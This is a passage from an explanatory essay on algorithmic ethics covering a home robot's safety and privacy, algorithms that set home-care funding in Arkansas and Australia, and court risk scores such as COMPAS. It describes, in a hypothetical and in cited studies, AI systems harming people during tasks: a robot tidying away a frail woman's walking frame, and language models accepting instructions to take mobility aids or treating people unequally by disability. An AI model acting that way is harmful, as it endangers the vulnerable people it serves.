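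1X also gives NEO a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car-crash testing. To calculate it, engineers take the average acceleration of the head over a short interval, in multiples of gravity, raise it to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the interval in seconds. They use whichever interval gives the highest result. A head that accelerates at 50 times gravity for a hundredth of a second scores about 177:

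50^2.5 × 0.01 ≈ 177

American crash rules allow a head-injury score of up to 700 for an adult over intervals of up to 15 milliseconds, so NEO's limit of 250 is reassuring about a blow from the robot. But the product page doesn't describe the test that produced the figure, and the score doesn't cover injuries to the rest of the body. If NEO gently nudges a frail woman who is unsteady on her feet, she may fall and break her hip even if its arm doesn't hurt her.

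### When a gentle action does harm

*Semantic safety* concerns whether an action that is physically possible and gentle would be harmful in its context. Suppose a woman asks NEO to tidy the living room and then dozes off in her armchair, with her walking frame beside her. NEO carefully carries the frame around the coffee table and puts it in the hall cupboard. An hour later she wakes up, needs the toilet, tries to walk without the frame and falls.

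NEO made its mistake after receiving the request, when it treated the walking frame as clutter. Checks for collisions, excessive force or dangerous objects wouldn't have caught this, because NEO didn't hit anything or use much force, and a walking frame isn't hot, sharp or particularly heavy. Checking the spoken request wouldn't have helped either, because "tidy the living room" is a harmless request.

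In the control chain that 1X described in 2025, a robot could easily move a walking frame without accounting for who needs it. The language model extracts the goal, then 1X's Redwood model controls the movements. Redwood learned from demonstrations, many of them in 1X's offices and employees' homes, where walking frames are presumably rare. The language model was probably trained on plenty of text about why people need them. To use that knowledge, the robot would have to query the language model about each object before moving it, with a question such as "Who needs this, and when?"

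A rule against touching walking aids would be too crude, because the same woman may want NEO to bring her walking frame from the bedroom. A written rule with exceptions, like those ALMI uses, could require NEO to leave a walking aid within its user's reach unless she asks otherwise. That would work well for this case, but it would not cover reading glasses, a hearing aid on the bedside table, or the chair that someone holds on to on the way to the bathroom, and nobody can list every object that might matter to a user.

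A human operator would probably notice the frame, but operators connect only for scheduled sessions, so none would be watching during ordinary tidying. And if 1X blurs the woman in the armchair to protect her privacy, an operator may find it harder to see that she is frail and that the frame is probably hers.

### Testing language models on robot tasks

Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested language models with instructions that included taking away mobility aids. Their study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), appeared in a journal in 2025. One of its two parts looks for direct discrimination, which means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. The researchers varied the description of the person in tasks that a robot might face, including deciding how close to come to a person, which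 facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home.

The models' answers depended on who the person was. For example, they labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Force limits don't prevent this unequal treatment, because a robot can frown at one visitor and smile at another without touching either. A single family would also find it hard to detect, since they would need to compare how the robot treats many different people.

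In the other part, the researchers gave the models open-ended instructions, some of them dangerous, violent or illegal. Models accepted instructions to take people's mobility aids, among other harmful requests. This is a more basic failure than the one in the living room, because the harmful step was in the instruction. The robot did not have to work out for itself that a task such as tidying included one.

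The study first came out in June 2024 and tested models that are old by the standards of late 2026, including GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. The study's failure rates can't be applied to the models that a company would put in a robot now. The researchers also tested language models' answers rather than complete robots, which might have other safeguards. Their argument for testing a model on robot tasks before anyone connects it to a body still holds, because a model that is polite in conversation can approve a harmful plan.

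The study also cites an earlier finding that a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. If a home robot with the same fault had to recognise people to blur them or slow down near them, it would give the least privacy and protection to the people it recognised least often.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, from March 2025, tests semantic safety more directly. Its questions are based on pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports, and it measures how often models agree with people about what a robot should do. The researchers also gave the models a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. The highest agreement was 84.3%, with a constitution that a model had generated and revised from the data. Agreement was lower with constitutions written by people.

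The benchmark's questions concentrate on situations where harm is a real possibility, and most chores aren't like that, so an agreement rate of 84.3% doesn't mean that a robot would do harm in 16 of every 100 tasks. But the benchmark is also easier than work in a home in one way, because each question identifies the situation to judge, whereas NEO would have to detect by itself that something in the room needed closer consideration. A later version of the benchmark comes closer to testing this by using generated videos in which a scene changes from safe to dangerous.

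Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests, and they are certainly better at controlling robots. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, which wasn't designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. But being able to control an arm is not evidence that a model has good judgement about what to pick up. 1X doesn't seem to have published semantic-safety results for NEO.

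### Pictures from inside the home

In 2020 iRobot gave people development versions of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to test. The machines photographed the testers' homes to provide training material for the company's AI. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of the workers shared pictures, including an intimate one, in closed groups on social media.

The testers had agreed to the data collection. iRobot and the firm that organised the labelling both said that sharing the images broke their contracts. This was true, but it did little to help the people pictured. The images were vulnerable because so many people had to see them for the training to work, and a robot's maker can have this problem even if its own computers are secure.

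NEO collects more data than a vacuum cleaner because it has microphones and its cameras are at roughly adult eye level. SMARTmania reports that even when NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers, which are not supposed to store it. Owners can refuse to let the company use their data for training. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying in its published answers that it doesn't build profiles of users or sell the data.

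Børnich told the Wall Street Journal more bluntly, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better." He called this exchange a social contract that buyers accept. That is hard to reconcile with letting owners opt out freely, unless 1X expects most of them not to. Asking households to opt in would be a fairer test of whether they accept the contract.

Security is more serious for a robot with hands than for a camera, because an intruder who gains access to NEO could open a door or move things around as well as watch the home. Requiring the owner's approval protects against a curious employee, but the approval is given through software, so an intruder who controlled the owner's account might be able to give it. A physical switch on the robot that disconnects remote control would be harder to bypass.

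### What the safety rules require

The main international standard for robots like NEO is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that fetch and carry. Under the standard, makers list the hazards their robot could create, such as batteries, sharp edges, collisions and navigation errors. They remove what they can through design, add protective measures such as force limits, and warn users about the remaining risks.

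The hazards covered by the standard also include wrong decisions by the robot. A maker can deal with these by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage they can do. In principle this covers the walking frame, but only if someone at the company thinks of it when listing the hazards. The standard doesn't list household situations in which a robot has to show good judgement.

Unlike the standard, which is voluntary, the EU Machinery Regulation is law. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027, the year 1X plans to start selling NEO outside the United States. The regulation requires makers to protect safety-related software against corruption and to take account of the psychological stress that working alongside a machine can cause. If a machine's behaviour changes through learning, its control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. When a learning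 system performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the machine stops, an independent body must assess that system.

These requirements are useful for a robot that keeps learning after its owner has bought it. They would do little for the woman in the armchair, because her walking frame was in the room NEO was supposed to tidy, and its task was to move objects. The strictest check may also not apply to the model that classified the frame as clutter, because a maker would probably not consider identifying clutter a safety function.

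### Learning in real homes

1X argues that robots have to learn in real homes because no two homes are alike and each one changes from day to day. Training in simulation is much faster, but it produces what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a practised routine perfectly until a kerb or a small child interrupts it, and then crashes. Simulations can include random obstacles, but they deal poorly with situations that nobody has recorded.

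Børnich describes the training data as a pyramid. The lower levels consist of internet videos and first-person videos of people doing tasks. The top level consists of sessions in which NEO fails and an operator takes over, because these show the right movements for the situation the robot couldn't handle. Redwood also learns from the failures. One Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots would gather data much faster than YouTube adds videos.

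Critics object that the first customers pay to take part in an experiment and can't fully withdraw from it. TechRadar quotes Kathleen McGee, who argues that once a company has trained a model on data from someone's home, it can hardly undo the training. Deleting the recordings doesn't remove what the model has learned from them, so an owner who opts out after six months can stop further use of her data but probably can't reverse the training already done on it.

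Companies can collect realistic training data without putting robots in people's homes. AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people remotely control robots in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. In San Francisco, a start-up called Asimov (no connection to the benchmark) sends cleaners covered in sensors to people's homes, with the first three hours free. AgiBot's approach doesn't involve private households. Asimov still records people's homes, but because a person does the cleaning, a gap in the training data can't cause an accident there. AgiBot thinks selling more robots is the better solution in the long run, because mock rooms can't match the variety of real ones.

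The makers are probably right that robots will need some data from real homes. Employees' homes, which 1X uses, are a reasonable place to start, provided that employees can refuse without harming their careers. But the early data will come mostly from people who work for a robotics company or can spend $20,000 on an unproven machine. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that help for elderly and disabled people is a later goal. Their homes contain the walking frames, pill boxes and grab rails that a robot most needs data on.

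Sending an immature robot to live with frail people would be dangerous. A company could instead furnish mock flats the way care recipients furnish theirs, ask occupational therapists which objects must stay where they are, and have healthy volunteers play the residents. If the robot put a walking frame in the cupboard, the volunteer could still get up and fetch it.

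## Algorithms that decide how much home care a person receives

Frail people who live at home still depend on human carers for help with washing, dressing and getting out of bed. Where the government pays for that help, nurses and other assessors used to decide how much each person got, but some governments have handed the decision to algorithms. These algorithms are implicit ethical agents, whose designers decide in advance which needs count and how much.

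### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care the applicant should have each week (The Markup, 2020). The state then switched to a system called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor asked a fixed set of questions, such as whether the person needed help with eating or using the bathroom. An algorithm used the answers to put the person in a group with a set number of hours.

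*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes one claimant, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. She uses a wheelchair, has stiff hands and needs help to get out of bed, bathe and go to the bathroom. A nurse had allotted her 56 hours of care a week, or eight hours a day. In 2016 the algorithm allotted her 32 hours a week, or about four and a half a day, although her needs hadn't changed.

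The new system cut hours for nearly half the people on the programme, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of those cuts were wrong even by the algorithm's own rules. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and during the case advocates discovered that the company running the software had made mistakes in handling conditions including diabetes and cerebral palsy, which Dobbs has.

The claimants alleged that the switch had reduced their hours by 43% on average and left them without enough care. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, upheld a temporary order against the new rule because a lower court had found that the claimants would probably win. In May 2018 a county judge struck down the rule because the state hadn't properly notified the public before adopting it, but neither ruling determined how many hours of care anyone needed.

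### One answer near a boundary

An invented example shows how a small change in the answers can lead to a big cut. An assessor scores five tasks (getting out of bed, washing, dressing, using the toilet and eating) from 0 for no help to 3 for full help. The algorithm adds up the scores and looks up the hours:

| Total score | Hours of care a week |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 7 |
| 5–9 | 16 |
| 10–15 | 30 |

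Rosa needs full help with getting up and washing, and some help with dressing and using the toilet. She can eat by herself. Her score is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 10, so she gets 30 hours.

A year later, another assessor visits Rosa on a good day. Rosa doesn't like to complain, and says she can dress herself if someone reminds her. The assessor gives her 1 for dressing, one point less than last time. This lowers her total to 9 and cuts her care by almost half, to 16 hours.

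The table also gives everyone in a group the same hours, despite large differences between them. Someone who scores 5 gets 16 hours, as Rosa now does with a score of 9. A nurse who could set the hours herself would probably give them different amounts, and would be unlikely to cut Rosa's care by 14 hours because Rosa said she can manage her buttons.

An algorithm could assign hours for each point instead of sorting people into groups. If each point were worth two hours, Rosa's care would fall from 20 hours to 18. But groups are easier to budget for, and it is easier to tell someone her group than to explain a formula.

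### From an interview to a budget in Australia

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, gives older people a budget for care instead of a number of hours. The programme has eight levels of ongoing support, each with its own quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the budgets at 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. A person placed one level too low can lose about 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

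The assessor interviews the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, or IAT, a digital form that includes 11 standard clinical tests. She uses whichever tests apply. An algorithm then works out the level from her answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describes three steps in internal papers released under freedom-of-information law:

1. The algorithm measures what the person can do without help.
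2. It considers how well her current help meets her needs.
3. It looks for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar results in the first two steps.

Under draft rules from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025), compounding factors are significant if together they indicate much higher care needs than similar people have. The software determines this with regression equations, which weight each factor using formulas fitted to data.

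A second algorithm decides how long the person waits for her funding. Under the draft rules, urgent cases have a target of one month. For everyone else, the department sets the target by multiplying a current waiting time by 0.25 for high priority, 1 for medium and 1.25 for standard. If that waiting time were eight months (an invented figure), the target would be two months for high priority, eight for medium and ten for standard, so someone who just missed high priority would have a target four times as long.

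These waits matter because some conditions get worse quickly. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. She faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

### Why assessors can't change the result

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists the levels for ongoing home support among its automated decisions. An assessor chooses the answers, but she has to accept the level the algorithm produces, even if it puts someone at level 3 and she thinks the person needs level 4.

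Early guidance had promised assessors an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, but the department removed it before the launch. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

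Assessors can still override the tool in a few situations, such as when they recommend end-of-life care, short-term rehabilitation or a move to a care home. The department said in its briefing papers that it would monitor how often they did so and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers.

The department says nobody has the legal power to approve a different level of care, because the rules set exact criteria for each one. This explains why an assessor has to comply, but not why the government wrote rules that leave no room for her judgement.

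The testing doesn't provide a good reason either. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial and hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions, and did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding.

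The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to improve the algorithm. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It seems that nobody trialled the final version as the sole decision-maker before it began setting people's budgets.

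### How many reviews succeeded

A person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao counted 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
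| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

Only 22% of all finalised requests succeeded, but the success rate was 59% among the 224 in which the department either upheld or changed the decision.

Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate. People with good reason to complain are more likely to ask for a review, which pushes the success rate up. But many people given the wrong level of care may never ask, because they don't know how the algorithm set it or are too ill to spend months arguing.

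### What changed in 2026

The government has made several changes but has not given assessors the final say. On 3 June it announced faster assessments for people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the muscles, often quickly. The charity MND Australia had complained in April that the system was harming people with the disease, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026).

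Another change lets assessors escalate a complex case when the level doesn't seem to match the person's needs. They can edit the assessment, but the algorithm still decides the level. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thinks this avoids the deeper questions about the tool. HelloCare (2026) called the June change a real improvement for people in absurd situations, but agreed that the main problem remained.

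Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. A Senate committee also recommended changing the law to allow this, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably, and wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He recommended a law letting the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong.

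The department only "noted" his recommendation, and at the end of October 2026 assessors still couldn't override the level for ongoing home support. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

In the United States, a similar dispute concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, was bought by the insurer UnitedHealth. Experience Life reports that traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, but that private Medicare plans use algorithms to justify stopping payment much earlier. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth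 relied on nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and that about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises work by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use such software.

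### Measuring need

No test directly measures how much care a person needs, so these systems use proxies. Resource Utilization Groups rely on how much care similar people have used. But those people may have used little because carers were scarce or because relatives did the work for free, in which case the algorithm underestimates need.

Australia instead relied on experts, who estimated how much support a person would need from the answers in her assessment. Hindustan Times points out that experts disagree, and that a better method would check whether people who received a given level of care did well on it. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. The article also warns that the algorithm may systematically give less care than experts would.

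The second step of the Australian calculation could cause trouble too. Suppose a man can't wash or cook for himself, but his daughter does both for him every day. If the assessor records that his needs are being met, he could get a lower level than a man in the same condition who lives alone. That seems a fair way to share limited money, but if the daughter hurts her back, his budget will be far too low and he will have to go through another assessment to change it.

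Small errors in the tests also add up. If each of the 11 tests had a 5% chance of giving a wrong result (an invented figure), and the errors were independent, someone who took all of them would have a 43% chance of at least one error:

1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 0.43

Most people take fewer tests, and many errors wouldn't change the level. But an error can matter a lot for someone close to a boundary, as it did for Rosa.

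### Unusual conditions

Rare combinations of conditions are hard for any system that learns from past cases. If a combination affects one person in 5,000, the 2023 trial would have included about four people who had it, which is far too few to work out how much extra care such people need.

Taylor Fry found that fewer than 3% of the people in the trial had completed the questionnaires on incontinence or depression, probably because few of them met the criteria. So even for some fairly common problems, the department had detailed results from at most 660 people. Very few people took the memory tests either during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were.

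The third step of the algorithm is supposed to deal with complicated cases, but it can only consider factors on its list. Suppose a woman with arthritis in both hands is also going blind. Each condition may add something to her score. But many blind people rely on touch to find their way around a kitchen, and her hands hurt too much for that, so she may need far more help than the combined scores indicate. An assessor who watched her try to make tea would see this. The assessor can write it in the notes, but the algorithm won't use it if none of the form's questions covers it.

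### Errors that people can't see

Dobbs could see that she had lost 24 hours of care, but it took a lawsuit to reveal that the software had mishandled her condition. An individual appeal is unlikely to reveal such an error, because it deals with one person's hours. As Tech Policy Press points out, winning an appeal doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person with the same problem has to appeal as well.

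People disagree about whether the Australian algorithm can be checked. In an internal email in October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could examine it because it was "not a black box model", but acknowledged that the rules left out the regression equations. A year later the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because experts could probably understand the equations but couldn't check them without seeing them. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce people's results.

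He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that automated the calculation of welfare debts and got many wrong. One was to give people plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to publish the algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. An audit could find errors that no individual would notice, such as a condition that lowers everyone's level when it should raise it.

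### Consistency, cost and the missing override

There is a good case for using an algorithm. Without one, two people with the same needs can get different amounts of care because one has a more generous nurse or a more persuasive relative. The department argues that its algorithm gives people with similar needs the same funding. Money is also limited. More than 106,000 Australians were waiting for their approved level of support at the end of June 2026, so extra funding for one person may mean a longer wait for another.

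But removing the override achieves less consistency than it seems to, because assessors can still give the algorithm different answers about the same person. Rosa's two assessors disagreed by one point, and the algorithm turned that into a difference of 14 hours. Better training for assessors and second assessments for people close to a boundary would address the problem more directly.

The ban may also encourage assessors to adjust their answers. An assessor who can't change a level but can edit the form can help a client by describing her as slightly more disabled than she is. The assessor's judgement then still affects the result, but nobody can see it. Worse, the department plans to use assessment data to update the algorithm, so the altered answers could distort future decisions. If assessors could override the level openly, they could keep their answers accurate and record why they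 disagreed with the result. The software already prompts assessors for a reason in the few situations where it allows an override.

Cost is a more serious objection, because assessors meet the people who need care but don't have to fund it. The average gap between neighbouring levels in Australia is about 9,600 dollars a year. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with an average budget of 40,000 dollars, raising 5% of them by one level would add about 1.2% to the total, and raising 40% would add almost 10%. The government could therefore contain the cost by limiting how often assessors override the algorithm, or by requiring a second assessor to agree.

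An override would bring back some of the unfairness that the algorithm is meant to remove, since people with determined relatives would probably benefit most. It is also uncertain whether assessors would use it wisely, as it is with judges who see risk scores. The department could find out by letting randomly chosen assessors override the result, then asking independent clinicians to judge the care levels chosen by the algorithm and the assessor without knowing which was which.

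## Risk scores in courts

Australian care assessors have to accept the level an algorithm sets, but judges are normally free to ignore a risk score. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. A judge may see it when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial or what sentence to give. Like the care algorithms, the software behind these scores is an implicit ethical agent.

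### How past cases become a score

Developers start with the records of people who went through the courts several years ago. They check which people the police arrested again within a fixed period, often two years, and give each fact, such as age or earlier convictions, a weight based on how strongly it correlated with a new arrest. For a new defendant, the software adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a score.

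A new arrest is only a proxy for a new crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood far more than another, they will catch more of its drug dealers, and people with records like theirs will get higher risk scores than equally active dealers elsewhere.

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is for decisions before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes its three parts: a six-point score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. They depend on age and criminal history, but not on race or gender. The scoring rules are public. For the risk of missing court, a defendant gets:

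- 1 point if another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence
- 1 point for any earlier conviction
- 2 points for one missed hearing in the past two years, or 4 for two or more
- 1 point for a missed hearing longer ago than that

A man with an earlier conviction who missed one hearing last year has 3 points, which converts to 4 on the six-point scale.

A second formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for the judge. As Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, this formula also accounts for local resources and local tolerance for risk, so defendants with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties. The weights come from statistics, but officials make an ethical judgment when they set up the second formula, because they must decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

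COMPAS is a commercial risk-scoring tool from Northpointe, now called Equivant. It uses up to 137 answers from the defendant's file and an interview, including whether a parent ever went to prison. The company keeps the weights secret. Scores run from 1 to 10 and rank the defendant against a comparison group. An 8 means roughly that the defendant scored higher than 70% of that group, not that he has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Wisconsin, corrections staff can include the score in the report they write for the judge before sentencing.

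### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, then searched records for new arrests within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
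| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged by COMPAS | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had flagged, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom it had not flagged, was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

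Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Among the people COMPAS flagged, about six in ten reoffended, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could read a high score the same way for everyone. The company argued that the error rates differed because the two groups reoffended at different rates overall.

In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein described a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, so it kept too many reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. It also lowered the share of flagged people who reoffended, but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

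### Why both sides could be right

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects the two sides' figures:

false positive rate = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the false negative rate. Northpointe defended the tool's PPV, while ProPublica criticised its false positive and false negative rates.

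The identity comes from counting people. Take two invented groups of 300 and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 105 | 63 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 42 |
| Would not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 70/150 = 47% | 42/210 = 20% |

With a PPV of 0.6, the tool wrongly flags two people for every three it flags correctly. The group with more reoffenders therefore gets more wrong flags, as the bank's customers over 70 did in the earlier example. That group also has fewer people who would not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

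On ProPublica's figures, this explains most of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders, and so flagged fewer white defendants overall.

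### What a designer can choose

When base rates differ, a tool that makes mistakes can't have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups. Suppose a designer wants a false positive rate of 20% in both of the invented groups. If she keeps the PPV at 60%, the tool has to miss 70% of reoffenders in the first group, compared with 30% in the second. If she keeps the false negative rate at 30%, the PPV in the first group has to rise to 78%, so a flagged person in that group is more likely to reoffend than a flagged person in the second. She would probably also need a different cutoff for each race, which American law may not allow.

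A more accurate tool would reduce the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9 and the same false negative rate, the false positive rates would be about 8% and 3%. But people's behaviour over two years is hard to predict from their records, and no court tool comes close to that accuracy.

Unequal false positive rates may still be harmful even though arithmetic makes them hard to avoid. That arithmetic takes each group's base rate of reoffending as given, but the measured rate depends on whom the police arrest. If officers arrest Black people more often than white people for the same behaviour, a tool can predict arrests equally well in both groups and still overestimate how much crime Black defendants will commit.

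How much a false positive matters also depends on what the court does with the score. If a high risk of missing court leads to a text message the day before the hearing, a false positive does almost no harm, and the court might reasonably prefer scores that mean the same for everyone. If a high score leads to jail, someone who would have come to court can lose his job or his home. The false positive rate then deserves much more weight, because it measures how often such people are wrongly flagged.

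### State v. Loomis

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but accepted the less serious charges of fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high-risk, and the judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis appealed. He argued that he couldn't check a score whose formula was secret, that the score described groups and not him as an individual, and that it was wrong to take his gender into account. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

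The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

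These limits are hard to enforce because a judge who has read "high risk" may not know whether that label affected the sentence. The warnings also don't indicate how far to discount the score. A judge who knows that a tool may overestimate the risk for Black defendants still doesn't know whether to read an 8 as a 7 or a 5.

The secret COMPAS formula doesn't seem to be much more accurate than a simple one. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions predicted reoffending in the Broward County data about as well as COMPAS. A court could disclose a formula like that to every defendant.

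### The outcomes that nobody sees

A court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical written records. Forty of them make threats in the courtroom, and the judge keeps them in jail. Of the 60 he releases, 12 reoffend. A developer who has only the written records will give all such defendants a risk of 20%. If a court follows the score and releases all 100, and half of the 40 who made threats reoffend, the true rate will be 32%. The developer couldn't have found this mistake by checking the predictions against past cases, because those cases don't show whether the jailed defendants would have reoffended.

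Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a judge is too strict. If he jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nothing reveals the mistake, whereas his mistaken releases show up in the crime figures.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but researchers can estimate it by comparing judges. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York judges who had similar cases, some of whom released many more people than others. The lenient judges released some people whom the strict ones would have jailed, so the researchers could see what those people did. The team estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, but this was a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision.

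*Triage Score* (2026) evaluates the PSA using a newer randomised trial with records of all the information judges had, including the affidavits giving the grounds for each arrest. These records make it easier to compare defendants who looked alike to the judge but received different decisions. They would include the threats in the example only if somebody wrote them down.

### The trial in Dane County

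Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran an earlier trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that it lasted 30 months, between 2017 and 2019. A court employee numbered the cases as they came in, and the numbering in effect randomly determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The judge could release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail, which the defendant had to deposit before going free. Cash bail didn't always mean jail, because some defendants paid it and went home.

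Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They counted cash bail as a false positive if the defendant would have behaved well after release on signature. They counted release on signature as a false negative if the defendant then missed court or committed a crime.

Random assignment lets researchers measure a change in false positives without identifying each one. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants without bail when he does not see the PSA, and 560 of them behave well. When he sees the PSA, he releases 700 of another 1,000 without bail, and 580 behave well. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well if he had released them all, but random assignment should make these two numbers about equal. The judge must therefore have required unnecessary bail from about 20 fewer people in the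 second group.

In the real trial, the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues show what did change:

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
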